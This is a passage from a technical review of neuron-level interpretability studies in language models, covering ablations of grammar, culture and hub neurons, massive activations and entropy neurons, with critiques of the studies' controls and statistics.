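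This doesn't undermine the result for the top 0.5%, where the selected units did more than five times as much damage. It suggests that the specific effect comes from a small group of units and that a looser threshold obscures it. Reporting only the 15-point drop would overstate the units' importance, because little of that drop was specific to them.

The gap also depends on the type of ablation. Setting 1% of units to an average activation instead of zero lowered accuracy by 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. The effect also varies widely between models. Zeroing the selected 1% lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek, less than the average for random units.

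None of these ablations tests whether the shared units matter. The team always removed the units for one phenomenon and tested the same phenomenon. If subject–verb and anaphor agreement rely on common units, removing the units for one should harm the other more than it harms unrelated grammar. An overlap of about 20% leaves about four-fifths of each set unshared, and those units could account for most of the damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the shared units needs further causal tests. They also selected units by activation alone, not by attribution as Arora and colleagues did for agreement neurons, so some units may track grammaticality without influencing the output.

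### Separating culture from language

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, test whether removing one category's neurons harms the model's performance on the others. They looked for neurons specific to six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. Each MLP neuron computes two values from its input, passes one of them, the *gate*, through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. They count a neuron as firing when its gate is positive.

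For each neuron, they calculated how often it fires in each language, rescaled the six rates so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled rate for language $k$. A neuron that fires equally often in all six has the maximum entropy, $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. One with a rate of 0.75 for Danish and 0.05 for each of the others has an entropy of 0.96. Low entropy doesn't require a single language, though. A neuron that fires equally often in Danish and German and never in the other four scores 0.69.

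Namazifard and Galke defined language neurons as the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy on Wikipedia text. To find culture neurons, they repeated the procedure on a collection that includes proverbs, poetry, slang and statements from surveys of values. They then removed each culture's language neurons from its culture neurons. The remaining neurons, which they call *pure* culture neurons, made up 56.7% of culture neurons on average.

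They take this as evidence that culture is to a considerable degree separable from language. But the other 43.3% are also language neurons, and chance would give at most about 1%, so the result also shows a very strong association between the two. The split also depends on the threshold, since a neuron that just misses the lowest 1% for language counts as pure even if it strongly favours one language. Raising the language threshold to 5% could only reduce the number of pure neurons, without any change in the model.

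The ablations are better evidence. Namazifard and Galke set each culture's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in *perplexity* on text from all six cultures. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token. In all four models they tested, the large increases were mostly on text from the culture whose neurons they had zeroed. Effects on other cultures were minimal, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

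Removing only the pure culture neurons, which make up 56.7% of all culture neurons, produced about 76.3% of the effect of removing the whole set. The effect is therefore unlikely to come entirely from neurons that also meet the threshold for language.

It is less clear that the pure neurons represent culture. Wikipedia differs from proverbs, poems and slang in both style and cultural content, so a "pure" Danish culture neuron might respond to informal Danish. The perplexity tests used only text from the cultural collection. Measuring the damage to ordinary Danish prose and to English text about Danish customs would help separate culture from style and language.

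Namazifard and Galke also report no generic culture neurons, meaning pure culture neurons shared by all six cultures. Their selection method makes this result almost inevitable, because a neuron that fires about equally often for every culture has close to the maximum entropy and would be among the last selected.

Yamamoto (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored neurons by gradients instead of by how often they fire, and did find culture-general neurons. Suppressing the culture-general and culture-specific neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left general language understanding largely unaffected. Neurons specific to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures. Yamamoto found culture neurons mainly in early to middle layers, while Namazifard and Galke found them mainly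 in upper layers.

The choice of method also matters in models that process images. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) found that a selection rule based on the margin between activations identified culture-sensitive neurons better than one based on entropy.

### A shared core of weights

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for a core of parameters (single weights) that English, Chinese and French share, and for parameters specific to each language. In Llama 2 7B, one of their six models, each MLP neuron has 12,288 weights, so removing 1% of the weights could affect nearly every neuron without removing any neuron entirely. The results therefore don't show whether individual neurons are shared or language-specific.

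The team trained each model further on novels in each language separately. They scored each weight $\theta$ by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during that training:

$$I_L(\theta) = |\theta| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta^{(t)}}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_L$ is the loss on language $L$ and $t$ is the training step. The core consists of the 1% of weights with the highest sum of scores across the three languages. A high sum doesn't guarantee that a weight is shared, since scores of (9, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3) give the same total.

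For the language-specific sets, the team ranked weights by their percentile in one language minus the higher of their percentiles in the other two. A weight at the 99th percentile for French and the 95th for English and Chinese scores only 4, while a weight at the 40th percentile for French and the 5th for the others scores 35. The French-specific set can therefore leave out many of the weights that matter most for French. This makes it less surprising that removing a language-specific set does less damage than removing the core.

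Setting the core weights to zero raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model was far worse than random guessing.

Cui and colleagues also tested how well the models' final-layer vectors predicted brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language during brain scans. Removing the core lowered the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60.32%. They acknowledge that this drop could partly reflect the model's general collapse, and suggest comparing lesions that damage language modelling equally.

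Language-specific lesions had smaller effects. In an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the weights for one language worsened predictions of brain recordings most for native speakers of that language. The weights were selected without using the brain recordings, so the selection rule alone doesn't explain the match. English and French lesions each affected predictions for the other language's speakers more than for Chinese speakers, which resembles the higher overlap between similar languages in the agreement study.

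### Neurons for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

Ablation can also have a large effect when the sets of neurons overlap heavily. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help it predict words of each class, such as nouns. They measured the value that does not pass through the nonlinearity, which Namazifard and Galke leave out. Their prompts were unfinished sentences whose context made the next word's class clear.

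For each sentence, they scored neurons with Integrated Gradients and marked the top 5% in every layer. For each word class, they then listed the 100 neurons marked most often in each layer. Finally, they used a chi-squared test to keep only the neurons whose counts across the four classes differed significantly from the mix of classes in the data. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

The team disabled all of them at once and measured how often the model's predicted next word changed class.

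| Original class | Key neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The key neurons matter far more than random ones. But the team removed the neurons for all four classes together, so the result can't show that the noun neurons are specific to nouns. It would be the same if every neuron served all four classes.

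The lists appear to share many neurons. Four random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would contain about 396 different ones. The actual lists contained between 150 and 246, so each neuron appeared on about two lists on average.

The chi-squared test doesn't remove all of this sharing, because it only requires a neuron's counts to be uneven. The team used about 1,000 noun, 1,000 verb, 250 adjective and 150 adverb sentences to find the neurons. A neuron that ranked in the top 5% on 60% of the noun sentences and 50% of the sentences in every other class would pass the test ($\chi^2 \approx 10.8$, threshold 7.8), even though it is important for all four classes.

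The neurons that failed the test would make a better control than random ones. Across all layers, 1,395 of the 6,623 listed neurons failed, meaning they were often important but showed no significant preference for a word class. If disabling them changed the predicted class about as often as disabling an equal number of key neurons, the 41.2% would mostly reflect general importance. Disabling only the neurons on the noun list and measuring the effect on verbs, adjectives and adverbs would test selectivity directly.

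## Highly connected neurons in Qwen2.5

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a candidate hub in Gemma but didn't report the effect of removing it alone. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) switched off small groups of "hub neurons" in five models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open language models, and accuracy on exam questions fell sharply. They use "hub" to mean a neuron whose activation rises and falls with those of many others. Such a neuron doesn't necessarily affect many unrelated behaviours.

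### A graph of correlations

The graph covers one layer at a time. The team ran a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. Every pair of neurons has an edge, and its weight is the Pearson correlation between their activations:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{i,k} - \bar{h}_i)(h_{j,k} - \bar{h}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{i,k} - \bar{h}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{j,k} - \bar{h}_j)^2}}$$

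Here $h_{i,k}$ is neuron $i$'s activation at token $k$, and $\bar{h}_i$ is its average over the text. The weight is 1 if the two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Take four invented neurons over a text of four tokens:

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
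| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

All four averages are zero. For A and B, the products add up to 4, and dividing by $\sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{4}$ gives 0.71. The full matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.71 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.71 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

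A neuron's degree here is the sum of its edge weights, so A is the hub. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether negative correlations are counted by their absolute value, which could change the ranking. Multiplying all of D's activations by 1,000, or adding 1,000 to each, would leave the matrix unchanged because correlation doesn't depend on the scale or average of a neuron's activations.

A small network trained on these matrices explained 91% of the variation in Qwen2.5-0.5B's perplexity on new texts, compared with 40% for the same kind of network trained on activations. Some of this may come from the length of the texts. Chance correlations between unrelated neurons shrink as a text gets longer, so the matrix contains information about length, and models tend to predict longer texts better because they have more context. Training a predictor on length alone would show how much this matters.

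### The same hubs in every text

To find the hubs, the team averaged the matrices over all texts for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and took the 50 neurons with the highest degree. They then checked how often each one was also a hub in the matrices for individual texts. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every text. The paper gives the source of these texts as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in the main text, but as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, in the figure's caption.

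Chance can't explain this stability. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 neurons per layer by the paper's count, so if each text had 50 random hubs, any one neuron would be a hub in only about 5.6% of texts. Zheng and colleagues take the result as evidence of a "default network", like the stable pattern of connections that neuroscientists find in the brain across tasks. In a separate comparison of ten academic subjects, the average matrices for any two subjects had a correlation above 0.9.

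But a neuron can be a hub in every text even if it does the same thing in each one. For example, if something unusual always happens at the first token, the neurons that react to it will correlate with each other in every text.

### Setting the hubs to zero

To test causality, the researchers set 1% of the neurons in the middle layer of each of five models to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU. Zeroing a random 1% lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activation or the highest degree (the hubs) lowered it by at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs lowered it most in all five models.

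| Model | Reported drop without hubs | Intact accuracy, if 25% was left |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 82.8% |

The drops must be relative to the intact model's accuracy, because a loss of 57.5 percentage points would leave the 1.5B model with an accuracy of at most about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment in the paper, removing the least connected 25% of neurons from this model lowered its accuracy by 11.73%, to a little over 51%, so its intact accuracy was about 58% if that drop was relative or about 63% if it was in percentage points. A relative loss of 57.5% therefore leaves 25% to 27%, which means that the model did little better than guessing without its hubs.

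The last column of the table shows what each intact model would have scored if removing its hubs had lowered the score to exactly 25%. These scores are plausible and rise with model size, so the other four models probably ended up near chance too. If so, the larger models dropped more because they started from higher scores, and their larger drops are not evidence that they rely more on their hubs.

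Low-degree neurons matter much less. Removing the least connected 10% reduced the 1.5B model's accuracy by only 2.86%, and the models stayed above chance until half of the layer was removed. Degree is therefore a useful guide to which neurons can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

The units in this study are almost certainly coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Zheng and colleagues call the recorded activations "hidden states", the usual name for the residual stream's values after a layer. They list 768 neurons per layer for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B. These numbers match the widths of those models' residual streams, whereas each MLP in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. One percent of a layer is about 9 coordinates in the smallest Qwen model and 51 in the largest. Because every earlier block writes to each coordinate,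 setting one to zero is a much larger intervention than removing one MLP neuron.

The edges aren't connections through the model's weights either, since coordinates of the same vector don't feed into one another. Two coordinates can correlate because the output vector of a single MLP neuron in an earlier layer has large entries for both. The degree of a coordinate also depends on the choice of axes. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, their sum and difference hold the same information but have a correlation of 0.

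The collapse shows that the hubs are important as a group, but not that each one takes part in many distinct features. If later layers depend on some fixed value to process any text, removing it will ruin the model's scores in every exam subject. Once a model is guessing, its score can't show which abilities it lost first.

In one experiment that does compare subjects, Zheng and colleagues set individual neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B to fixed values from −2 to 2 and looked for neurons that affected some subjects more than others. Neuron 894 in layer 12 changed the model's outputs 3.57 times as much on science and technology questions as on social science questions, and they call it a "STEM neuron". They also describe it as "almost entirely dormant" for social science, which seems too strong, because it still had more than a quarter as much effect on those questions. A search over many neurons will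 also find some large ratios by chance, and answers to science questions may be easier to change if the model is less sure of them. It would be useful to compare the neuron's ratio with the average across all the neurons searched, and to repeat the test on new questions.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Researchers knew before this study that a few coordinates can be indispensable. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions with unusually large normalisation weights in BERT, an early transformer from Google, and similar models. Disabling all of these "outlier dimensions" in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, compared with 2.00 when the same number of random dimensions were disabled.

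*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links such dimensions to word frequency, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that they favour frequent tokens. If so, disabling a dimension could harm performance on many tasks even if it has only one general function.

Massive activations, a more extreme phenomenon, fit the Qwen results better. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values in one layer, and at most four of them are massive. These always appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while a typical value is 0.2.

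Setting these few values to zero where they first appear lowered LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would give about 40%, since three of the sets offer two options and the other two mostly offer four. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. When Sun and colleagues instead set the massive values to their average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore needs these values, but they can stay constant across inputs.

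Normalisation helps explain why zeroing a constant does so much damage. Suppose a token's vector has 1,600 coordinates, one equal to 4,000 and the others equal to 1. RMSNorm divides them all by the root mean square, which is about 100. The others shrink to 0.01, so later blocks receive almost the same vector for this token in every text. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to this token, called an attention sink, and receive nearly the same update each time. If the 4,000 becomes zero, the divisor falls to about 1 and the other coordinates become a hundred times larger, so the heads no longer receive the constant they had learned to use.

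In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wide range of models and found that some tolerate the loss. Zeroing the massive values raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million, but Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. The team found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Replacing the massive values with their averages was harmless in almost all the models.

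Small models can depend on massive activations too. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, and its accuracy fell from 41.21% to 21.09%. When they zeroed six random activations instead, accuracy was 40.55%. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports massive activations in Qwen3-4B, where the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. Qwen3-4B is from the generation after Qwen2.5, so the models that Zheng and colleagues tested probably have massive activations too, though this result doesn't confirm it.

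Researchers do not fully agree on whether models benefit from massive activations or merely end up with them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of how modern transformers are designed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers rebuilt the massive activation inside that channel, and interprets this as evidence that the activation has a function.

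The mechanism that produces the outliers may also involve only a few parts. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward block. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the block's output becomes a mix of a few MLP neurons' output vectors. A coordinate could therefore be critical because it triggers a massive value elsewhere, even if its own values are unremarkable.

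### How a massive activation could look like a hub

Two coordinates can be highly correlated just because both spike on the same token. Suppose one coordinate usually varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 but has a value of 20 on the first token of a 400-token text. If a second coordinate has a massive value on that token and is close to zero elsewhere, the correlation between the two is about 0.71, even if they have nothing in common on the other 399 tokens. Coordinates with massive values could thus have a high degree in every text, which would explain the stable hubs, and zeroing them could reduce a model's accuracy to chance, which would explain the collapse.

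Zheng and colleagues don't report whether their hubs are the coordinates with massive values. The explanation also depends on how those values vary across tokens, because a coordinate with the same large value on every token contributes nothing to a correlation.

Massive values would not necessarily top a ranking by average activation, so the comparison with the highest-activation neurons doesn't rule out this explanation. A value of 2,000 on one token of a 1,000-token text averages only 2, which is less than a coordinate that is 6 on every token. If the ranking kept the sign, a value of −2,000 would come last. LLaMA2-7B has ten coordinates that are moderately large on many tokens, and neither of its two massive coordinates is among them. The ranking could have picked coordinates like those ten instead of the massive ones.

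### Replacing the hubs with their averages

The best way to separate the two explanations would be to repeat the experiment, replacing the hubs' activations with their averages instead of zeros. If the Qwen models recovered, they would need the hubs only as constants. If they still collapsed, changes in the hubs' activations would matter, and massive activations acting as constants couldn't be the whole explanation.

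The averages would have to depend on the token's position. If a coordinate is 2,000 on the first of 500 tokens and 0 on the others, its overall average is 4. Setting it to 4 everywhere would remove the spike almost as completely as setting it to 0. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging starting tokens and later tokens separately.

A second control would remove the coordinates with massive values from the hub list, zero the remaining hubs, and compare the effect with that of zeroing random coordinates of similar size and variability. Zheng and colleagues ran a related experiment on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that also takes images. Zeroing its top 1% of hubs lowered its accuracy at counting objects more than zeroing its highest-activation neurons did. LLaVA's language part descends from LLaMA2-7B, so a simple first check would be to look for coordinates 1415 and 2533 among those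 hubs.

Even if the hubs passed these controls, researchers would still need to remove them a few at a time, so that the model stays well above chance, and measure the damage to unrelated tasks separately. Kovaleva and colleagues did something similar with BERT's two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. Disabling dimension 308 lowered BERT's score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and 2.2 on a test of grammar, while disabling 381 lowered it by 4.4 and 22.2. The earlier formula for how many behaviours a unit effectively serves gives about 3.3 out of eight tasks for 308 and about 5.5 for 381. These figures are rough because the tasks use different measures, but they suggest that 381 is closer to a hub. Neither dimension is irreplaceable, though, since BERT lost less than 3 points on every task when the team disabled both *before* training it on that task.

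## Neurons that matter on many unrelated prompts in Llama 3.1

The hubs in Qwen2.5 are almost certainly coordinates of the residual stream. A single MLP neuron that mattered on almost any text would be more surprising, but two studies of Llama 3.1 8B, one by Arora and colleagues and one by Shilov and colleagues, may have found some while looking for small groups of neurons behind particular behaviours. A few neurons kept appearing whatever the prompt was about, and both teams set them aside without testing what they do.

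### Two lists of neurons

Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in their case studies because these neurons appeared in every dataset at many token positions. They describe the neurons as "always activated" and conclude that these don't seem to provide useful information about any specific task.

Shilov and colleagues instead defined an always-on neuron numerically, as one that ranks among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. Since a layer has 14,336 neurons, an average neuron makes the top five on about 0.035% of prompts. Seventeen neurons passed the 20% threshold, but they name only the four in the layers of the "an" community.

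| | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Named in both papers | L2/N4786, L5/N7012, L13/N4208 |
| Named only by Arora and colleagues | L6/N5866, L7/N6673, L9/N4255, L10/N11570, L11/N11321, L16/N1241, L18/N7417, L20/N3972, L23/N306 |
| Named only by Shilov and colleagues | L12/N13860 |
| Removed by Shilov and colleagues but not named | 13 others |

The two lists can be compared only in the six layers of the "an" community. In those layers, all three neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded are also always on. This is very unlikely to be chance, because two neurons picked at random from the same layer have a 1 in 14,336 chance of being the same. The full lists could share between 3 and 12 neurons.

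The match is more impressive because the studies differed so much. Arora and colleagues used the Instruct model, chat prompts and RelP, while Shilov and colleagues used the base model, mostly web text and ordinary gradients. Meta made the Instruct model by training the base model further, so a given neuron number refers to the same neuron in both. The three shared neurons seem to have stayed important through that training.

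The match also helps rule out a less interesting explanation for each list. The chat prompts all had the same template and ended in "Answer:", so a neuron that only responds to the template could appear in every circuit, but the web text had no such template. A quarter of the main prompts came from mathematical web text, so a neuron that was important on 85% of those and on no others would still count as always on under the 20% rule, but it would probably not appear in circuits for antonyms. These explanations remain possible for the neurons named in only one paper.

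### Why a constant neuron can score highly

A neuron can get onto either list without carrying any information about the prompt, because both scores estimate the effect of setting its activation to zero. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on every prompt and the slope of the output with respect to that activation is always 0.2, its score is always 0.6.

The agreement experiments scored differences in activation between paired sentences, so the constant neuron would get (3 − 3) × 0.2 = 0. Arora and colleagues list 100 high-scoring entries for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", and none of the 12 excluded neurons is among them. This is consistent with those neurons being constant, but a neuron whose activation varies with the topic and is the same for "secretary" and "secretaries" would also score zero.

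Another weakness of the score in the case studies is that it measures contributions to the sum of the five highest logits. Adding 1 to every logit raises this sum by 5 without changing any probability, so a neuron could appear in every circuit without affecting the model's predictions. Shilov and colleagues used a score based on the log-probability of the top token, which such a shift doesn't change. The evidence that a neuron affects predictions is therefore stronger for the four always-on neurons they name than for the nine that only Arora and colleagues name.

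Even that score only ranks neurons within their own layer. If a layer contributes little to a prediction, its top neuron may contribute little too.

### What the sufficiency tests leave open

Shilov and colleagues don't explain why they keep the always-on neurons in their sufficiency tests. The "an" experiment shows that the four always-on neurons can't replace the six community neurons, but it doesn't measure how much the six depend on the four.

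The appendices don't resolve this, because the comparison of scoring methods, the baseline with shuffled communities and the subset tests on three more communities all keep the always-on neurons. The paper also doesn't report what happens when only these neurons are removed from an intact model.

The claim that a small group is "sufficient" therefore depends on neurons that aren't counted in it. If the 17 always-on neurons are spread evenly over the 30 layers in the search, a community that explains twelve layers is accompanied by about seven of them. A community of 16 neurons would then be a set of about 23. That is still a tiny share of the neurons in those layers, and the comparison with shuffled communities remains fair because the real and shuffled communities keep the same always-on neurons.

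Setting the four neurons to their average activations would be more informative than setting them to zero as well. If zeroing them made the prediction collapse, they might be helping to choose a word after "an", or later layers might just need a constant that they supply. The second explanation is realistic, because many models need their massive activations only as constants.

### How a neuron can change the model's confidence

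Researchers have found out how some other general-purpose neurons work. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies *entropy neurons*, which make a model more or less confident but rarely change its top prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

Entropy neurons in the final layer have unusually long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they did nothing.

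The explanation depends on the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. A singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the stream into perpendicular directions and shows how much weight the matrix gives each one. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the matrix gives very little weight to the last dozen or so. Stolfo and colleagues call these the effective null space and found that entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. They measured this with the same kind of score that Feucht and colleagues used to find the addition neurons.

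A neuron's output there can still affect the logits because it makes the stream vector longer, which increases the divisor in the final normalisation. In an invented example, the stream has four coordinates. The unembedding multiplies each of the first three by 3 to get the logits for tokens A, B and C, and does not use the fourth. An entropy neuron adds 4 to the fourth coordinate.

| Step | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
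|---|---|---|
| Stream | (2, 1, −2, 0) | (2, 1, −2, 4) |
| Root mean square | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stream after division | (1.33, 0.67, −1.33, 0) | (0.8, 0.4, −0.8, 1.6) |
| Logits for A, B, C | 4, 2, −4 | 2.4, 1.2, −2.4 |
| Probabilities | 0.88, 0.12, 0.0003 | 0.76, 0.23, 0.006 |

The neuron makes every logit 40% smaller, which makes the model less confident in its prediction but keeps the tokens in the same order. The loss rises slightly when the model is right, from 0.13 to 0.27 if A is the correct token, and falls by more when it is wrong, from 2.13 to 1.47 if B is correct.

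The example uses RMSNorm, as Llama models do. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing, but the mechanism is the same.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the divisor change (the total effect) and once keeping it at its original value (the direct effect). In the invented example, the direct effect would be zero. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger than the direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

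The mechanism is stronger in some models than in others. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons went through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. One possible reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A Pythia model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than the same model trained without it.

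### When the model becomes less confident

At least some of these neurons respond strongly to context, although Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov, who noticed them earlier, speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Models usually become very confident in the second copy because they can predict each token by copying from the first. Neuron 2,378 in the last layer became more active in the second copy. When the team stopped its activation from rising above its average in the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with shorter repeats, it fell by up to 20%.

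The neuron's activation comes partly from induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Disabling one of these heads lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated passages lowered it only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition, whatever the repeated words are.

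*Token-frequency neurons* affect confidence differently, by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. For example, if three tokens make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of a corpus, the natural logarithms of their frequencies are about −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9. Subtracting the average gives 2.3, 0 and −2.3. A neuron that adds 0.1 times this pattern raises the first logit by 0.23 and lowers the third by the same amount.

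When a language model is uncertain, it tends to predict tokens at roughly their overall frequencies. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M lowers confidence and moves the predictions closer to those frequencies. It does so by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

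The importance of these neurons also differs between models. In Pythia 1B, removing token-frequency neurons changed the distance between the predictions and the overall frequencies about as much as removing entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, removing entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

Both kinds of neuron act on very different texts, but each has one recognisable function. Some communities in Llama also act on a broad range of prompts, but have an even narrower effect. Shilov and colleagues reviewed 1,378 communities by hand and classed about 5% as promoting one token in unrelated contexts, sometimes where the token was wrong.

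### Universal neurons

The term "universal neuron" refers to similarity between models, not to a neuron that is always on. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that started training from different random weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in the small model.

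Most universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, unlike always-on neurons. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical text. These look like feature-specific neurons that several models learned independently.

By studying the neurons' weights, Gurnee and colleagues also found some with more general functions. These include entropy neurons, whose mechanism Stolfo's team later explained, and neurons that switch attention heads off. The latter make a head attend mostly to the first token, so it adds little to the residual stream. Such a neuron could affect many behaviours if the head it controls takes part in many of them.

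A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons through training. They appeared early, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predictions. This shows that the neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't show that each one is a hub, since the loss would also rise if every neuron affected only its own feature.

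### Three readings of an always-on neuron

The neurons that both Llama studies set aside could plausibly be doing at least three different things, and a single neuron could do more than one of them.

| Reading | Activation | Likely result of setting it to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Bias term | Nearly the same on every prompt | Almost no change |
| Regulator of confidence or scale | Varies with how predictable the text is | Confidence changes, but the top token usually doesn't |
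| Shared step in many circuits | Varies with the content of the text | The top token changes on many unrelated tasks |

The *bias* reading fits the description "always activated", and a constant neuron would do well on both scores. But a neuron whose activation ranges from 2 to 10 is also always active, and it can carry a lot of information. Recording the activations over varied text would help distinguish the two cases, but neither paper reports this for these neurons.

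If the neurons are *regulators*, they can't be the final-layer kind that Stolfo and colleagues describe. The neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded are in layers 2 to 23 of 32 (counting from 0), and Shilov and colleagues left the last two layers out of their search. A neuron in an earlier layer can make the stream longer too, but this weakens the input to every later block, which may change the answer as well as the model's confidence in it. RelP also holds the divisor fixed, so it doesn't count effects through normalisation. The 12 excluded neurons must therefore affect the logits in some other way, even if it is only to raise them all by the same amount.

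A *shared step* would be the most interesting result, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. Switching off attention heads is one possible example, though RelP would miss that effect because it also holds attention weights fixed. To support this reading, researchers would need to show that the neuron's activation carries information that several unrelated tasks use. They could copy the activation from one prompt into another, as Feucht and colleagues did with subspaces for sums, and check whether the answer changes predictably.

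Setting the neurons to zero could harm many unrelated behaviours under all three interpretations, so that test alone can't tell us which interpretation is right. Such harm would show that the neurons are hubs in the broad sense used here, but a neuron that only supplies a constant is not involved in computing any particular answer.

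## What a refusal direction acts on inside the model

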